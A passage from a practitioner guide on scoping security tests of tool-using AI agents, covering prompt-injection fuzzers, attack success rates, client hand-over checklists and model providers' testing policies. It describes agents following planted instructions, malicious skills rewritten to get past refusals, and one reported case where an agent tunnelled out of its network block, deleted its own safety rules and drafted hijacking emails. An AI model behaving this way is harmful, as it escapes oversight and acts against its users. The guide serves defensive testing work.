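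The lower figures are more useful to a tester because they mean that a test of a real path will often fail on the first wording, and fail again if the tester just repeats it. Neither of the higher figures predicts how an attack on a client's agent would go. The repaired requests spell out the steps, as a cooperative user might, while an outsider's planted text has to compete with whatever the user asked for. The 100 vulnerabilities were ones that ChainFuzzer had already triggered, so a high rate on the second attempt was likely.

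Confirmation also depends on the test environment. Wu and colleagues note that a chain ending in an outbound request won't trigger if the test network blocks such requests, even though the same chain may work in production. The test environment therefore has to match production in these respects, or the tester has to report the difference.

### VeriGrey

Indirect injection matters most for the support agent, and *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) aims to automate testing for it. VeriGrey plants text in something the agent reads while it works on a user's task, and records the sequence of tool calls that follows. If a text fails but causes the agent to use a new tool, or to use tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps it for further variation. A language model then rewrites it to make the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task.

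Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a simpler fuzzer that ignored the tool calls and rewrote texts without considering the user's task. Each fuzzer had up to 100 runs per user task in AgentDojo and was scored on the share of attack goals it achieved at least once.

| Model in the agent | Simpler fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
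| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The researchers built the simpler fuzzer themselves because the published tool it imitates was not available, so the comparison may slightly overstate VeriGrey's advantage. They also switched off VeriGrey's two features one at a time, using GPT-4.1. Its score fell to 59.6% without the tool-call records and to 44.0% without the link to the user's task. The link contributes more, and a human tester can use it without special software by reading what users normally ask the agent to do.

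A weak attack can also make a guard look better than it is. One common guard repeats the user's request after every tool result, to keep the model on its task. With this guard, the simpler fuzzer's score on a sample of the tasks fell from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's fell only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A guard that limited the agent in advance to the tools its task needed was more effective, cutting VeriGrey's score to 17.4%.

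Zhang and colleagues then tested two widely used products. On Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attack goals and the simpler fuzzer achieved six. One of the nine was stealing login keys. The agent twice accepted the planted instructions but failed to carry them out, then succeeded on a later attempt with a different command. A tester who saw only the two failures might have concluded that a guard had blocked the attack, but the tool trace showed that the agent was already trying to follow the instructions.

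The other product was OpenClaw, whose users can download skills, packages of instructions and code written by other users. Zhang and colleagues tested it with ten malicious skills that security scanners had flagged. With each of three models, OpenClaw carried out the malicious action for one of the ten original skills. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using at most 20 runs for each, and OpenClaw carried out the action for all ten with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. With one rewritten skill, the agent identified the text as a probable attack but still ran the attacker's command.

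The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues chose skills whose harmful effect would be visible in the log. Still, nine refusals out of ten would have looked good to a client, and 20 runs per skill overturned nearly all of them. A refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence that a path is absent. It is one result for one text and one model version, and the client may change the model next month.

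When the direct test shows that the harness will carry out the call, the report should describe the path as open downstream and give the upstream result as a count, such as "0 of 59 runs, with six different texts". The tester should call a path absent only if the code or permissions block it regardless of what the model writes.

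## Scoping questions and questions about the tester's skill

A test of the support agent can fail because nobody told the tester that the agent can restart services, or because the tester knew this but didn't know how to attack the restart tool. A client can prevent both problems by asking questions before signing a contract. The client's engineers can answer questions about what the agent can do, but the tester has to show that they know how to attack it.

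### Replacing the tester, then the client

A question is about scope if its correct answer would stay the same when a different firm carried out the test, and about skill if the answer would stay the same when the same firm worked for a different client. This is a homemade rule of thumb, not part of any standard. Scope here includes the rules of engagement, because those also come mainly from the client.

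The correct answer to a scoping question depends on the system, whatever a tester or client says. A careless tester may report that model output never reaches a shell, while a careful one may find the route within an hour, but both are testing the same code. A scoping question can therefore stay open until the test is over. The client may not know whether its agent can gain extra privileges, and may want a test for that reason.

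Some questions are neither scoping questions nor questions about the tester's skill. The price of a test depends on both the client and the tester, so the client has to split that question into parts. The meaning of LLM05 in OWASP's 2025 list is the same for every client and tester, so anyone can look it up. A firm's rule on how long it keeps client data is also the same for every client, but it is a business policy, not a skill.

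Scarfone and colleagues also separate skill from scope in their planning advice. They describe the assessors' skills in one place and put basic questions about scope, authorisation, logistics, sensitive data and incidents in the assessment plan. They prefer operational experience to classroom training, and suggest bringing in a specialist when a system has parts that ordinary testers don't know, such as industrial control equipment. Agents are good candidates for specialist help too, and OWASP wants teams that test them to have both AI and offensive-security expertise.

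Most subjects that come up before a test have a question of each kind:

| Scope: same answer whoever tests | Skill: same answer whoever the client is |
|---|---|
| Does text the model writes reach a shell? | How would you prove that it does? |
| Which account does this tool use? | Show a past finding where a tool exceeded its user's rights. |
| Who can edit the documents the agent reads? | How do you check that a planted document reached the prompt? |
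| What checks a tool call's arguments before the call runs? | How do you test that check without relying on the model to write the call? |
| Which tools run on another company's MCP server? | What do you report when you can't see the code behind a tool? |
| Who approves a payment, and what does the approver see? | Describe a test in which you got past a human approver. |
| What later runs or opens the files the agent writes? | How do you find effects that appear after the session ends? |
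| Which model version and settings run in production? | What do you change after an attack fails, and when do you stop? |

The client's engineers can answer the questions in the left-hand column before the client chooses a tester. The client can then send the same answers to every bidder, which makes the quotes comparable.

The right-hand column needs evidence, because any firm can say it tests tool calls. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultant's guide, lists what a finding must record for someone else to reproduce it: the exact input, the system's version and configuration, the full output, the access conditions, and the class of harm. A client can ask for an old report with the names removed and look for those five things. If the test was of an agent, the client should also look for the tool trace and a log from the system that received the call.

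### Splitting a mixed question

How long a test takes depends on both the agent and the tester, and an estimate in days that accounts for neither is a guess. PTES bases time estimates directly on the tester's experience in the area, then adds 20% for interruptions. The scoping question is "How many execution calls are there, and how many input channels could lead to each?" The support agent has two operations tools and seven input channels, so there are at most 14 combinations, whoever does the testing. At 59 runs per combination and a minute per run, that is about 14 hours of machine time. The question about skill is "How many different attacks did you try on each path in your last test, and how did you decide to stop?"

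CSET gives another example in its guiding questions for choosing red-teaming software, where it asks whether the team has the skills to write any custom code a tool needs to connect to the target system. The client can answer "Through which interfaces can outside software send text to the agent and read its tool calls?" The tester can respond to "Show us code you wrote to connect a testing tool to an unfamiliar agent." If the two are combined into one question, a capable team may answer yes before finding out that the agent has no such interface.

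### Three published lists

Most existing question lists cover either scoping or the tester's skill. Devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook* has 87 questions for a client to answer before a scope is written. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from Schellman, a firm that sells such tests, has six. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (February 2026) is meant to help buyers compare testing firms and automated tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises those criteria in 16 items: five signs of a strong vendor, three of a weak one, three operational features and five points about data handling and hosting.

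The table below sorts the items by the rule of thumb. Terms of business and general planning go under "neither". An item counts towards the last column if it concerns what the model can cause to happen, with what authority, or whether the vendor tests such actions safely.

| List | Items | Scope | Skill | Neither | Output to execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devansh | 87 | 86 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
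| Schellman | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OWASP criteria, from Help Net Security | 16 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Another reader might move an item or two between columns, but probably not enough to change the pattern.

Devansh's eleven questions cover calls to external services, running code, browsing, files, databases, plugin permissions, webhooks, and the tools, sub-agents, sensitive resources and privileges available to an agent. Including questions about support for tool calls, custom plugins, kill switches and human review would bring the count to fifteen. None of the 87 questions directly covers what the harness checks between the model's output and the tool. The closest one, on how the client validates plugin outputs, is about what comes back from a tool. The playbook does list unvalidated output among common mistakes and calls for test cases on Improper Output Handling, but a client that worked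 only from the questions could still miss the problem.

Devansh's further claim that a client who can't answer all 87 questions isn't ready to scope a test seems too strict. A company that rents its model usually can't find out where the training data came from, and doesn't need to know that to establish that `ops-account` can restart a service. It would do better to answer the eleven properly, add a question about argument checks, and come back to the model's context window if somebody needs it.

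Schellman's scope questions cover whether the client uses an established provider's model, whether it hosts its own, whether it has trained or fine-tuned one, and what it wants from the test. Another question is about the tester's methodology, and the remaining one is about how the test fits into the client's wider security strategy. The list comes closest to covering execution in a remark about output handling, which Schellman explains as how the application displays the response. That includes browser rendering but not shells or payments.

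A client could therefore answer all six questions without mentioning that its agent runs commands. The goals question might prompt the client to mention this, because Schellman tells clients to consider the worst thing that could happen. Schellman's page, updated in June 2026, has the same six questions as the Cloud Security Alliance's copy from April 2024, despite two years of growth in agents.

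The vendor criteria contain no scope questions, which is reasonable in a guide to choosing a vendor. Two items concern execution. One is a warning about vendors who test the model's output but never its tool calls or workflow actions. The other is whether the vendor can safely sandbox destructive tool calls.

The criteria do depend on a scoping question, though. OWASP sets different expectations for "simple" systems, such as chatbots, and "advanced" ones that call tools, so the buyer must first know which it has. In a review of the guide, the testing firm usd (2026) objects that a supposedly simple chatbot may connect to internal services or trigger business actions. usd sells its own threat modelling as the alternative, but the objection is sound. A purchasing department could easily classify the support agent as a helpdesk chatbot and then choose a vendor by the wrong set of criteria.

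Help Net Security also gives the rate of unsafe tool calls as an example of a metric that buyers should demand. That rate depends on both the agent and the tester's skill. If a vendor reports that 2% of its attacks on another client's agent led to unsafe calls, the agent may have been well built or the attacks may have been poor. A buyer can learn more from how the vendor arrived at the number.

### What each confusion costs

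Devansh blames bad tests on inadequate scopes rather than bad testers. The vendor criteria are based on the opposite concern, that many vendors only know how to run a packaged set of prompts. Both are real problems that tend to produce a clean report.

A client might hire an excellent tester but supply only a login to the chat window that its support staff use. The agent would then receive whatever the tester types as a staff member's request. If staff are already allowed to restart services, persuading the agent to restart one isn't privileged execution. The tester can't file a ticket as a customer, can't see the tool trace, and may never learn that log lines enter the prompt. Questioning the agent will reveal some of this, but the agent may also describe tools it doesn't have. The tester could then report that the agent resisted manipulation in chat, and the client could wrongly take this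 as evidence that it resists manipulation through tickets. RockCyber points out that an agent's refusals in chat don't show whether a poisoned document can make it leak data.

CSET compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars might give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker might provide personnel files. Lockpicks could even hurt the smooth talker's chances by making employees suspicious. If the team fails to open the vault, the bank learns only about the methods it equipped the team to try.

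A client that hands over its source code, a full tool inventory and test accounts might still learn little if the firm it hired runs a stock set of attack prompts. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new injection attacks against agents' defences instead of reusing fixed ones. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so a firm using it would report nearly the same result for a client with excellent guards as for a client with none. The generated attacks raised the success rate back to a meaningful level against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack.

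*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which the attacker observes what the defended agent does and revises the attack text. It took the most successful attack of each kind against each of several defences. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. Both models are small and open, so the percentages won't carry over to a large commercial model, but CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a much bigger gap in the same direction.

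Stock prompts are still useful. In a few cases *AutoDojo*'s attacks did worse than the stock ones, mostly against weak defences, because the benchmark requires each new attack to differ from the known ones. Running the stock prompts first takes little effort and may expose a vulnerability within an hour. Relying on them alone is a problem, especially since, as *AutoPI* (2026) argues, results from a fixed set increasingly reflect how outdated its prompts are as models improve.

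The two halves of a path also require different skills. Given the code and a test environment, a competent application tester with no experience of language models can send a crafted tool call and see whether the harness stops it. Finding text that makes the model write that call takes someone who can learn from the model's refusals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared people with an automated search on selected scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. This doesn't show that one hired tester would do as well, and newer tools such as *AutoPI* may have narrowed the gap.

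A client that can't find a specialist could therefore get a useful answer about the downstream half from a good conventional tester with full access, but should ask that tester to report the upstream half as untested.

### Leaving the scope open

A list of paths suits *coverage-led* testing, in which the tester works through the list and records the result for each path. *Objective-led* testing starts from a goal, such as reading payroll data or getting a false refund paid, and lets the tester find a way to achieve it. OWASP recommends both for agents. For coverage, it says the client and tester should agree beforehand which layers to test, how deeply and with how many inputs, and it counts anything left out as a finding. For objectives, it suggests pursuing the goal over several sessions and routes, including through other agents and by wearing down the people who approve actions.

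According to PTES, clients often resist giving testers a list of targets because they think finding the network is the tester's job and makes the test realistic. PTES describes this approach as ideal if the law allowed it. There is a good case for testing agents without a list, because an attacker doesn't get one and a list written by the developers will leave out whatever they overlooked. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested are unlikely to have listed invisible text in an issue as an input. A list of single tools would also leave out the multi-tool chains that ChainFuzzer found.

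Published accounts of AI red teaming give this view some support. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, describes red teaming mainly as imitating real attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond benchmarking the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has become too narrowly technical and proposes involving managers, lawyers and risk staff in thinking about what could go wrong after release. They might well ask what happens when a tired approver clicks yes, a question that someone tracing arguments through code would probably miss.

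Most of this supports leaving the tester's methods open, which a scope can do while still naming the systems. PTES requires named targets because the tester might otherwise break into a machine that belongs to a hospital or a government agency. Such accidents happen more easily with an agent, because a network tester can choose not to attack an excluded host, but planted text may lead an agent to call a tool that the tester did not intend to target. An exclusion therefore needs a technical block, such as replacing the real payment tool with a dummy.

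An open scope also makes a failed attack harder to interpret. An agreed list of paths keeps the test's coverage the same whichever firm does the work. When the scope is only an objective, coverage depends on the team, so two weeks without reaching the payroll data may reflect the team's habits as much as the agent's security. Objective-led testing can prove that a route exists but gives weak evidence that none does. A client that wants to know whether outsiders' text can reach privileged execution should start with the list and use the remaining days for an objective.

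Even a purely objective-led test needs some things settled in advance:

- **The goal and what counts as reaching it.** *Reality Check* (2025), on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, says that red-teaming exercises need detailed instructions, rules of engagement and a way to identify violations. For payroll data, the parties must decide whether one row in the tool trace is enough or the data has to leave the company. RockCyber adds that the client should decide beforehand how severe a finding must be to block a release, or it will move the threshold to meet the launch date.
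- **Where the attacker starts.** A customer with a ticket, a supplier with an email address and an employee with a login have different rights, so the parties should agree which of them the tester plays.
- **Permission and exclusions.** The client signs for its own systems, and outside owners sign for theirs.
- **Data.** The usual rules on storing and deleting it matter more here, because a tester whose goal is payroll data may succeed and end up holding real salaries.
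- **Incidents.** Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to settle whether testing stops if the testers find a real intruder, and who may restart it. In an agent, the sign of an intruder might be an instruction in the memory store that the tester didn't plant.
- **An end date.** A list runs out, but a tester who hasn't reached the goal can always try one more thing.

None of these requires the client to reveal how the agent works inside, and whether it should do so is a separate dispute.

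## What the client must supply

In *black-box* testing, the tester starts with only what an outsider has, such as a web address or a customer's login. With *documented access*, often called white-box testing, the client also provides code, diagrams and settings. Either can be a good choice, but the decision affects how much the client must prepare.

### Black-box testing or documented access

Outside testers can sometimes compromise an agent without special access. In a July 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that republishes work by professional firms, a testing team described taking over a consumer assistant using only the chat window available to any customer. The chat effectively let users run shell commands, so the team asked the agent to run them. When the agent found its route to the internet blocked, it tried one network-tunnelling service after another until the team had a terminal with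 administrator rights in the agent's container. The agent's safety rules were text files that its account could edit. The team removed them, then had the agent write an email with hidden instructions meant to hijack another user's agent.

The article covers one unnamed product, and the team sells this kind of test. The product was an easy target because it gave everyone a shell. Someone who attacks the support agent by filing tickets can't see its tool calls or ask it to help fix a failed attempt. Even so, a client can't safely assume that outsiders who don't know how the agent works are harmless.

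*AI Security*, a page by the security testing firm SRLabs, describes a case in which testers reached the identity tokens held by a public assistant without touching the model. The company had left a debugging mode switched on, which led the testers to administrator credentials and from there to the tokens. SRLabs cautions that one case shows such a route exists but not how common it is.

The IBM testers, Eykholt and colleagues, received the GitHub assistant's application code and an infrastructure diagram, and attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment. They note in a footnote that the code and diagram sped up the analysis but were not required, and that a determined attacker could infer similar information by interacting with the assistant.

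That footnote supports both sides of the dispute. If outsiders can work out the design, a black-box test is realistic. But an attacker can spend months on it, while a tester with two weeks has to take time from finding other flaws to redraw a diagram the client already has. For most clients, the tester's limited time should matter more than realism. For example, the assistant's command filter banned one risky option but missed a similar one, which someone reading the code can spot in minutes. To test each guess from outside, a tester would have had to file an issue, tag it and wait for the agents to finish. Eykholt and colleagues don't say how much time they saved, so the claim that testers find more per day with documented access rests on this kind of reasoning, not on a measurement.

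Documentation also has a drawback, because a tester who reads it first may adopt the developers' view of the system and overlook the same things they did. SRLabs tests first as an ordinary user, then with knowledge of the prompts and tool wiring, and finally with access to the architecture and code. That order makes sense because testers can't return to an outsider's view once they have read the documents. In a ten-day test, one or two days as an outsider is probably enough.

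### Ten things to hand over

AppSec Labs' *Tool Use, Function Calling and Agency* asks clients for four things before a test: a list of the tools and what each can do, accounts at more than one privilege level, a view of the calls the model makes, and a non-production environment. These are a sensible minimum, but testing an agent that reads text from outsiders requires six more.

| Item | Scoping decision that depends on it | What the tester assumes if it is missing |
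|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which execution calls to test, and which to replace with dummies | The agent can do anything its account can do |
| Input channels and who can write to them | Which attackers the tester plays, and where they plant text | Outsiders can write to every channel |
| Harness code or a data-flow diagram | How many days the downstream half needs | Nothing checks a tool call before it runs |
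| Sandbox, network and secret settings | Whether the test continues after a command has run | No sandbox, an open network and readable secrets |
| Approval rules | Whether the approvers are part of the test | Every call runs without approval |
| Model version, prompts and configuration | Which system the reproduction rates describe | The results hold only for whatever ran that day |
| Logs and traces | What will count as proof | A failed attack is inconclusive |
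| Test accounts at each permission level | Which differences in authority the tester can check | The least trusted user gets the agent's full authority |
| Non-production copy | Whether the tester may carry out damaging actions | Irreversible calls must not run, and their paths stay open in the report |
| Permission from outside owners | Which connected services the tester may touch | The owner has refused |

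Testers make pessimistic assumptions about the agent because an optimistic guess would remove a path from the test without anybody checking it. These assumptions also give the client a reason to answer. If the client won't describe its sandbox, the testers will report every shell command as though it ran on an unprotected server.

### A sample inventory row

The tool inventory takes the most work. A spreadsheet would give each tool one row, but a row is easier to read turned on its side. For the support agent's restart tool, it might say:

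| Field | Entry | Where the client finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `restart_service`, from the company's own code | Source code |
| Arguments | `service`, free text that the model writes | Source code |
| What consumes them | A shell command on the operations server | Source code |
| Guards | An allowlist checks the tool's name, and nothing checks `service` | Source code |
| Account | `ops-account`, shared by every session | Deployment settings |
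| What the account can do | Restart any service on 14 servers | Permission settings on those servers |
| What the task needs | Restart the print server and the mail relay | The support team |
| Who can influence the call | Customers, through tickets, and anyone whose text reaches the logs | Prompt-building code and log settings |
| Side effects | Users lose their connection, and running jobs stop | The service's owner |
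| Reversible? | The service returns within a minute, but interrupted jobs are lost | The service's owner |

The last two fields determine what the tester may do. A tester can restart a dummy service fifty times to measure a reproduction rate, but can't take back a payment or an email to a customer, so the tools that send those need dummy backends before the first run. AppSec Labs also has testers compare what each tool can do with what the product needs, looking for write access where read access is enough, or bulk operations where the product needs only one record. Here the account can reach 14 servers, although the task needs two services.

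SRLabs illustrates that comparison with a helpdesk assistant that needs to read the ticket its user opened and search the public help articles. Its token also lets it read every ticket and the internal wiki and call the user management system, and the token works outside the application. An attacker who can steer the assistant could use all of that extra access.

### Why the code can't supply the permissions

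The source code provides only the first four fields. It may contain the name `ops-account`, but the servers determine what that account can do, which is why Cui's AgentSecGraph found no evidence of privilege for any of its candidates. An administrator can also expand the account's permissions without changing the agent's code.

Two agents with identical code could have very different authority if one company replaced its cloud host's default role, a ready-made set of permissions, and the other kept it. For example, the starter kit for AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, gives each new agent a default role. After researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a problem, AWS added a warning that these roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" and not recommended for production.

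*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads deployment files as well as code, looking for exposed credentials, MCP servers with too many privileges, and unsafe data flows in Python. On a benchmark of 22 samples, it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. Clients should therefore hand over configuration files with the code. But a file may name a role without listing its current permissions, and the benchmark doesn't include a client's live cloud account.

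Without run-time facts, testers can also overestimate an agent's risk. According to *AgentLens* (2026), static analysis may report risks that nobody can trigger under the agent's workflow and guardrails. For example, a file-writing tool that looks dangerous in the code may run under an account that can write to only one scratch folder.

The tester can check the authority fields quickly. The cloud host, database or operating system can usually list an account's current permissions. The tester then uses the account on the test copy, without the agent, to try an action that should work and one that shouldn't. If the client can't supply the list, the tester has to find the account's limits one attempt at a time, which takes much longer and usually misses some.

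### How an inventory goes wrong

A developer asked to list an agent's tools will probably list only the ones their team wrote. The team writing on Mondaq often finds that an agent can do more than its product team intended, because a convenience, such as letting the agent install helper programs, has become a general way to run commands. *ACaM* (2026), a paper on modelling what agents can do, argues that the list should cover everything the code permits, not just what the agent was designed to do or usually does.

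Some tools come with the framework. OpenClaw's default agent can run programs on the user's machine, and Eykholt and colleagues note that companies often base proprietary agents on open-source projects like it, or copy them outright. A company that does this inherits the tool that runs programs, even if none of its developers asked for it.

Users add other tools, as they could with the tool builder on the second platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested. Coding assistants have the same problem on a larger scale, because each developer may have connected different MCP servers. SRLabs therefore inventories the extensions, skills and MCP servers on developers' machines and establishes how far each can reach. Devansh's questionnaire also covers whether users can add plugins. If they can, the inventory needs a row for the ability to add a tool, because a list of current tools won't stay complete.

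Other tools are loaded at run time, and an MCP server may have changed its tool list since the client wrote the inventory. Even if the inventory lists the right tools, its descriptions of what they do may be wrong. SRLabs describes poisoned tools that return correct results while reading files or forwarding data elsewhere.

### Comparing the inventory with what the model receives

The model learns which tools it has from the request that the harness sends it, so that request is the best check on the inventory. The client can log requests in the harness, or the tester can put a proxy (a program that relays and records traffic) between the harness and the model. The comparison then takes a few lines:

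```
declared = names_in(client_inventory)
received = set()
for request in captured_requests:
    received.update(tool.name for tool in request.tools)

print(received - declared)    # the model has these, but nobody listed them
print(declared - received)    # listed, but the model never received them
```

The captured requests have to come from many kinds of session, because the harness may build a different tool list for a customer's ticket, an employee's chat and a scheduled job. Each permission level also needs its own session. The harness may add tools halfway through a task, so the tester should read every request in a session. The tester should also read each request in full, because tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, may appear in a separate setting.

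A tool that the model receives but the client didn't list goes into scope at once, and the tester must then establish which account it uses and what authority it has. The harness may still run a listed tool that the model never receives, if the model writes its name. AppSec Labs treats a harness that trusts whatever function name the model produces as a sign of a flaw. The tester can check whether the harness does this by sending a crafted call for the missing tool. If the call runs, the tool stays in scope, because text that names it could be enough to trigger it.

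Besides matching names, the tester should save each tool's description and argument format and compare them again on the last day. If an MCP server has rewritten a description during the test, the earlier results apply to a slightly different agent. When a tool's code is available, the tester also compares the description with what the code does.

### Prompts, model version and input channels

The tester checks the *model version, prompts and configuration* the client supplied against the same captured request, which normally contains the model's name, the operator's instructions and settings such as randomness. The client still has to add what a single request doesn't show, such as a backup model that takes over when the main one is busy. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations after a change of model or version, since neither change can be assumed harmless.

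The client should also say where the agent's instructions are stored and which accounts can edit them. The assistant that the Mondaq team attacked could rewrite its own safety rules. A tester who finds that an agent can do this should treat every safety rule in its instructions as absent.

For the *input channels*, the client lists each source of text in the prompt and everyone who can write to it. The tester puts a different marker in each channel and searches the captured requests for the markers. Finding a marker confirms its channel. If a request contains text that the tester can't trace to a listed channel, the list is incomplete. The markers don't show who can write to a source, so the tester checks that in the source's permission settings. For example, contractors may be able to edit a wiki that the client describes as internal.

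### Code, sandbox and approvals

If the client won't release all of the *harness code*, it can usually show the parts that matter: the function that builds the prompt, the one that carries out tool calls, and the tools themselves. An engineer can go through these with the tester on a shared screen. The next best option is a *data-flow diagram*, which should show each place where text passes from one component to another, the account used there, and the position of every guard. AppSec Labs wants testers to find out whether a check sits in the prompt, in the harness, or in the system that receives the call.

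A diagram shows what its author believes about the system, so the tester has to check it. Inserting crafted tool calls after the model will show whether each guard is where the diagram puts it. If the client supplies neither code nor a diagram, the tester assumes there are no guards and allows more days to find out whether that is true.

The *sandbox, network and secret settings* include the folders the agent can reach, the outside addresses it may contact, the names of any credentials stored there, and what remains after a session ends. A setting labelled "no internet access" may be misleading because, as SRLabs points out, a sandbox without internet access can still reach an internal package registry (a store of software) that has it. The best check is for the client to open a terminal inside the sandbox, so that the tester can see what is reachable without having to get the agent to look.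 The tester can also leave a file, start a new session and see whether the file is still there.

*Approval rules* should specify which calls need a person's consent, who gives it and when, what that person sees, and who can switch approval off. The tester triggers each kind of approval once and compares the approver's screen with the arguments in the log. If the screen omits or shortens an argument, the approver is consenting to something they can't fully see. The tester also checks whether the model can supply the confirmation itself, which AppSec Labs lists as a sign of a flaw. This can happen when the harness accepts any "yes" in the conversation without checking who wrote it.

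### Logs, accounts and a copy to attack

Eykholt and colleagues note that a production agent's work may span many hosts and services. A client may have plenty of network traffic records but no records of tool calls. SRLabs explains that a monitor outside the agent captures what crossed a boundary, whereas the harness can record which tool the model called, with which arguments and under which identity.

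The tester checks the *logs* on the first day by running a harmless call and looking for it in both the harness's trace and the receiving system's log. The second log matters because the Mondaq team found that an attacker can sometimes go from a small foothold to full control of the host without the agent's own logs showing it. If the harness keeps no trace, the client can add one or let the tester record the traffic with a proxy. Without a trace or a recording, the report can include successful attacks but shouldn't claim that any attack failed.

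*Test accounts* let the tester work out which execution calls are privileged. For the support agent, the client should supply accounts for two customers, a member of the support staff and an administrator. AppSec Labs asks for two owners of data, here the two customers, so that the tester can recognise a call that fetched somebody else's record. The tester first uses each account without the agent to see what it can do, then compares this with what the agent will do for that account. When the agent passes work to another agent, the tester also checks whether the original user's rights are passed on with the request. AppSec Labs warns of agents that establish the user's identity once and reuse it at every later step, and of sub-agents with more privilege than the user who made the request.

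The tester needs a *non-production copy* of the system because, in AppSec Labs' words, "a successful test causes real actions". Without attacking production, the tester can check that the copy matches it by comparing captured requests from both systems and the permission lists of the accounts they use.

The credentials in the test copy need a separate check before any attack. The copy may still hold the production mail token, in which case a successful injection could email a real customer. Every credential should belong to a test account, and every connected service should be a test version or a dummy. If there is no copy, the tester can still read code, check permissions and try calls that are easy to reverse. For a payment tool, the tester would stop at the last check before the payment and report how far the call got.

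### Permission from other companies

The outside owners whose permission matters usually include the companies behind the model, the cloud host and some connected services. Most hosts let customers attack their own applications without asking. They disagree about attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which a tester of the upstream half may have to make. The relevant rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Microsoft's rules of engagement for security testing, an AWS (2025) policy on responsible AI and Google Cloud's acceptable use policy. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

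| Company | Testing the client's own application | Getting past the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed if it is lawful and the system's owner authorises it | Only with Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| OpenAI | No "unsolicited safety testing" | Not allowed, apart from case-by-case exceptions |
| Microsoft | Allowed on Azure, its cloud service, without prior approval | Encouraged within the client's own account |
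| AWS | Allowed without prior approval for services on its list | Not allowed, even with other companies' models |
| Google Cloud | Allowed without notice if it affects only the client's projects | Not allowed unless the contract permits it |

Anthropic allows authorised security tests in its section on attacking computer systems, but its ban on bypassing guardrails is in a different section, has no such exception, and lists prompt injection as an example. Because the ban concerns harmful outputs, it probably doesn't cover a ticket that makes the support agent restart a dummy service. But a client shouldn't rely on that reading when it can ask Anthropic for a written answer.

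OpenAI's wording leaves a similar doubt, because the policy doesn't define "unsolicited" and the client has asked for the test but OpenAI hasn't. OpenAI may require written terms for any exception it grants, and the exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Permission given to a testing firm for one client may therefore not extend to the next.

Both companies can cut off access, so if the test and the production support agent share an account, a suspension could stop the production agent too. A separate account avoids this, as long as the model provider knows what it is for, because Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

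Customers can also apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This helps when a real-time block interrupts legitimate work, but it may change the test result, because an agent on an adjusted account might write a tool call that the production agent would not write. Reproduction rates should therefore come from an account with the same safeguards as production.

Microsoft is the most open to testing of the five, with conditions. Its Azure guidance requires an outside tester to have explicit written authorisation from the customer, which Microsoft won't grant on the customer's behalf. A tester who finds a flaw in Microsoft's own service must stop at the first proof and report it. So if the agent's sandbox belongs to Microsoft, the tester may try to break out but may not explore further if they succeed. Microsoft also bans using its services for phishing or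 social engineering against others, which could affect a test that sends misleading emails to human approvers. The rules don't cover GitHub, which Microsoft owns but which has its own process.

AWS requires no approval for penetration tests of a customer's own resources, but it requires a request form for other simulated events, including red-team exercises, so it matters what the client calls the test. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits the waiver to listed services, so the client has to look up each service its agent uses. Some services allow no testing. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* prohibits customers from running any security tests on that product, which runs contact centres. If a support agent takes its tickets from Connect Customer, the test needs a dummy in place of that product.

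Two companies' rules can apply to one model. Anthropic's policy covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, may automatically check for breaches of AWS's terms or the model provider's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google's own rules also overlap. According to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers needn't announce a penetration test of their own project, but they must still follow the acceptable use policy, which forbids testing Google's services for vulnerabilities or evading their filters.

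The tester should check that the permissions cover the right systems and dates. To check a client's claim to own a system, the tester can borrow a method from AWS's own testing service, which requires the customer to add a specified text record to the domain's DNS before the test can start. Even an authorised test may trigger an alarm. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt tests, and advises customers who receive an abuse notice to reply with their authorisation and a description of the work, so the tester should have both ready.

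The inventory shows which other owners the client has to ask for permission, including the companies that run remote MCP servers, mail services and payment systems. If an owner refuses or doesn't reply, a dummy server can record the arguments the agent would have sent and return a plausible result. The tester then reports the path as tested up to the edge of the client's system.

Some testing can begin before these answers arrive. A crafted tool call never goes to the model provider, so the tester can start checking the harness's guards as soon as the client has signed the authorization to test its own systems.

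## A worked scope for one agent

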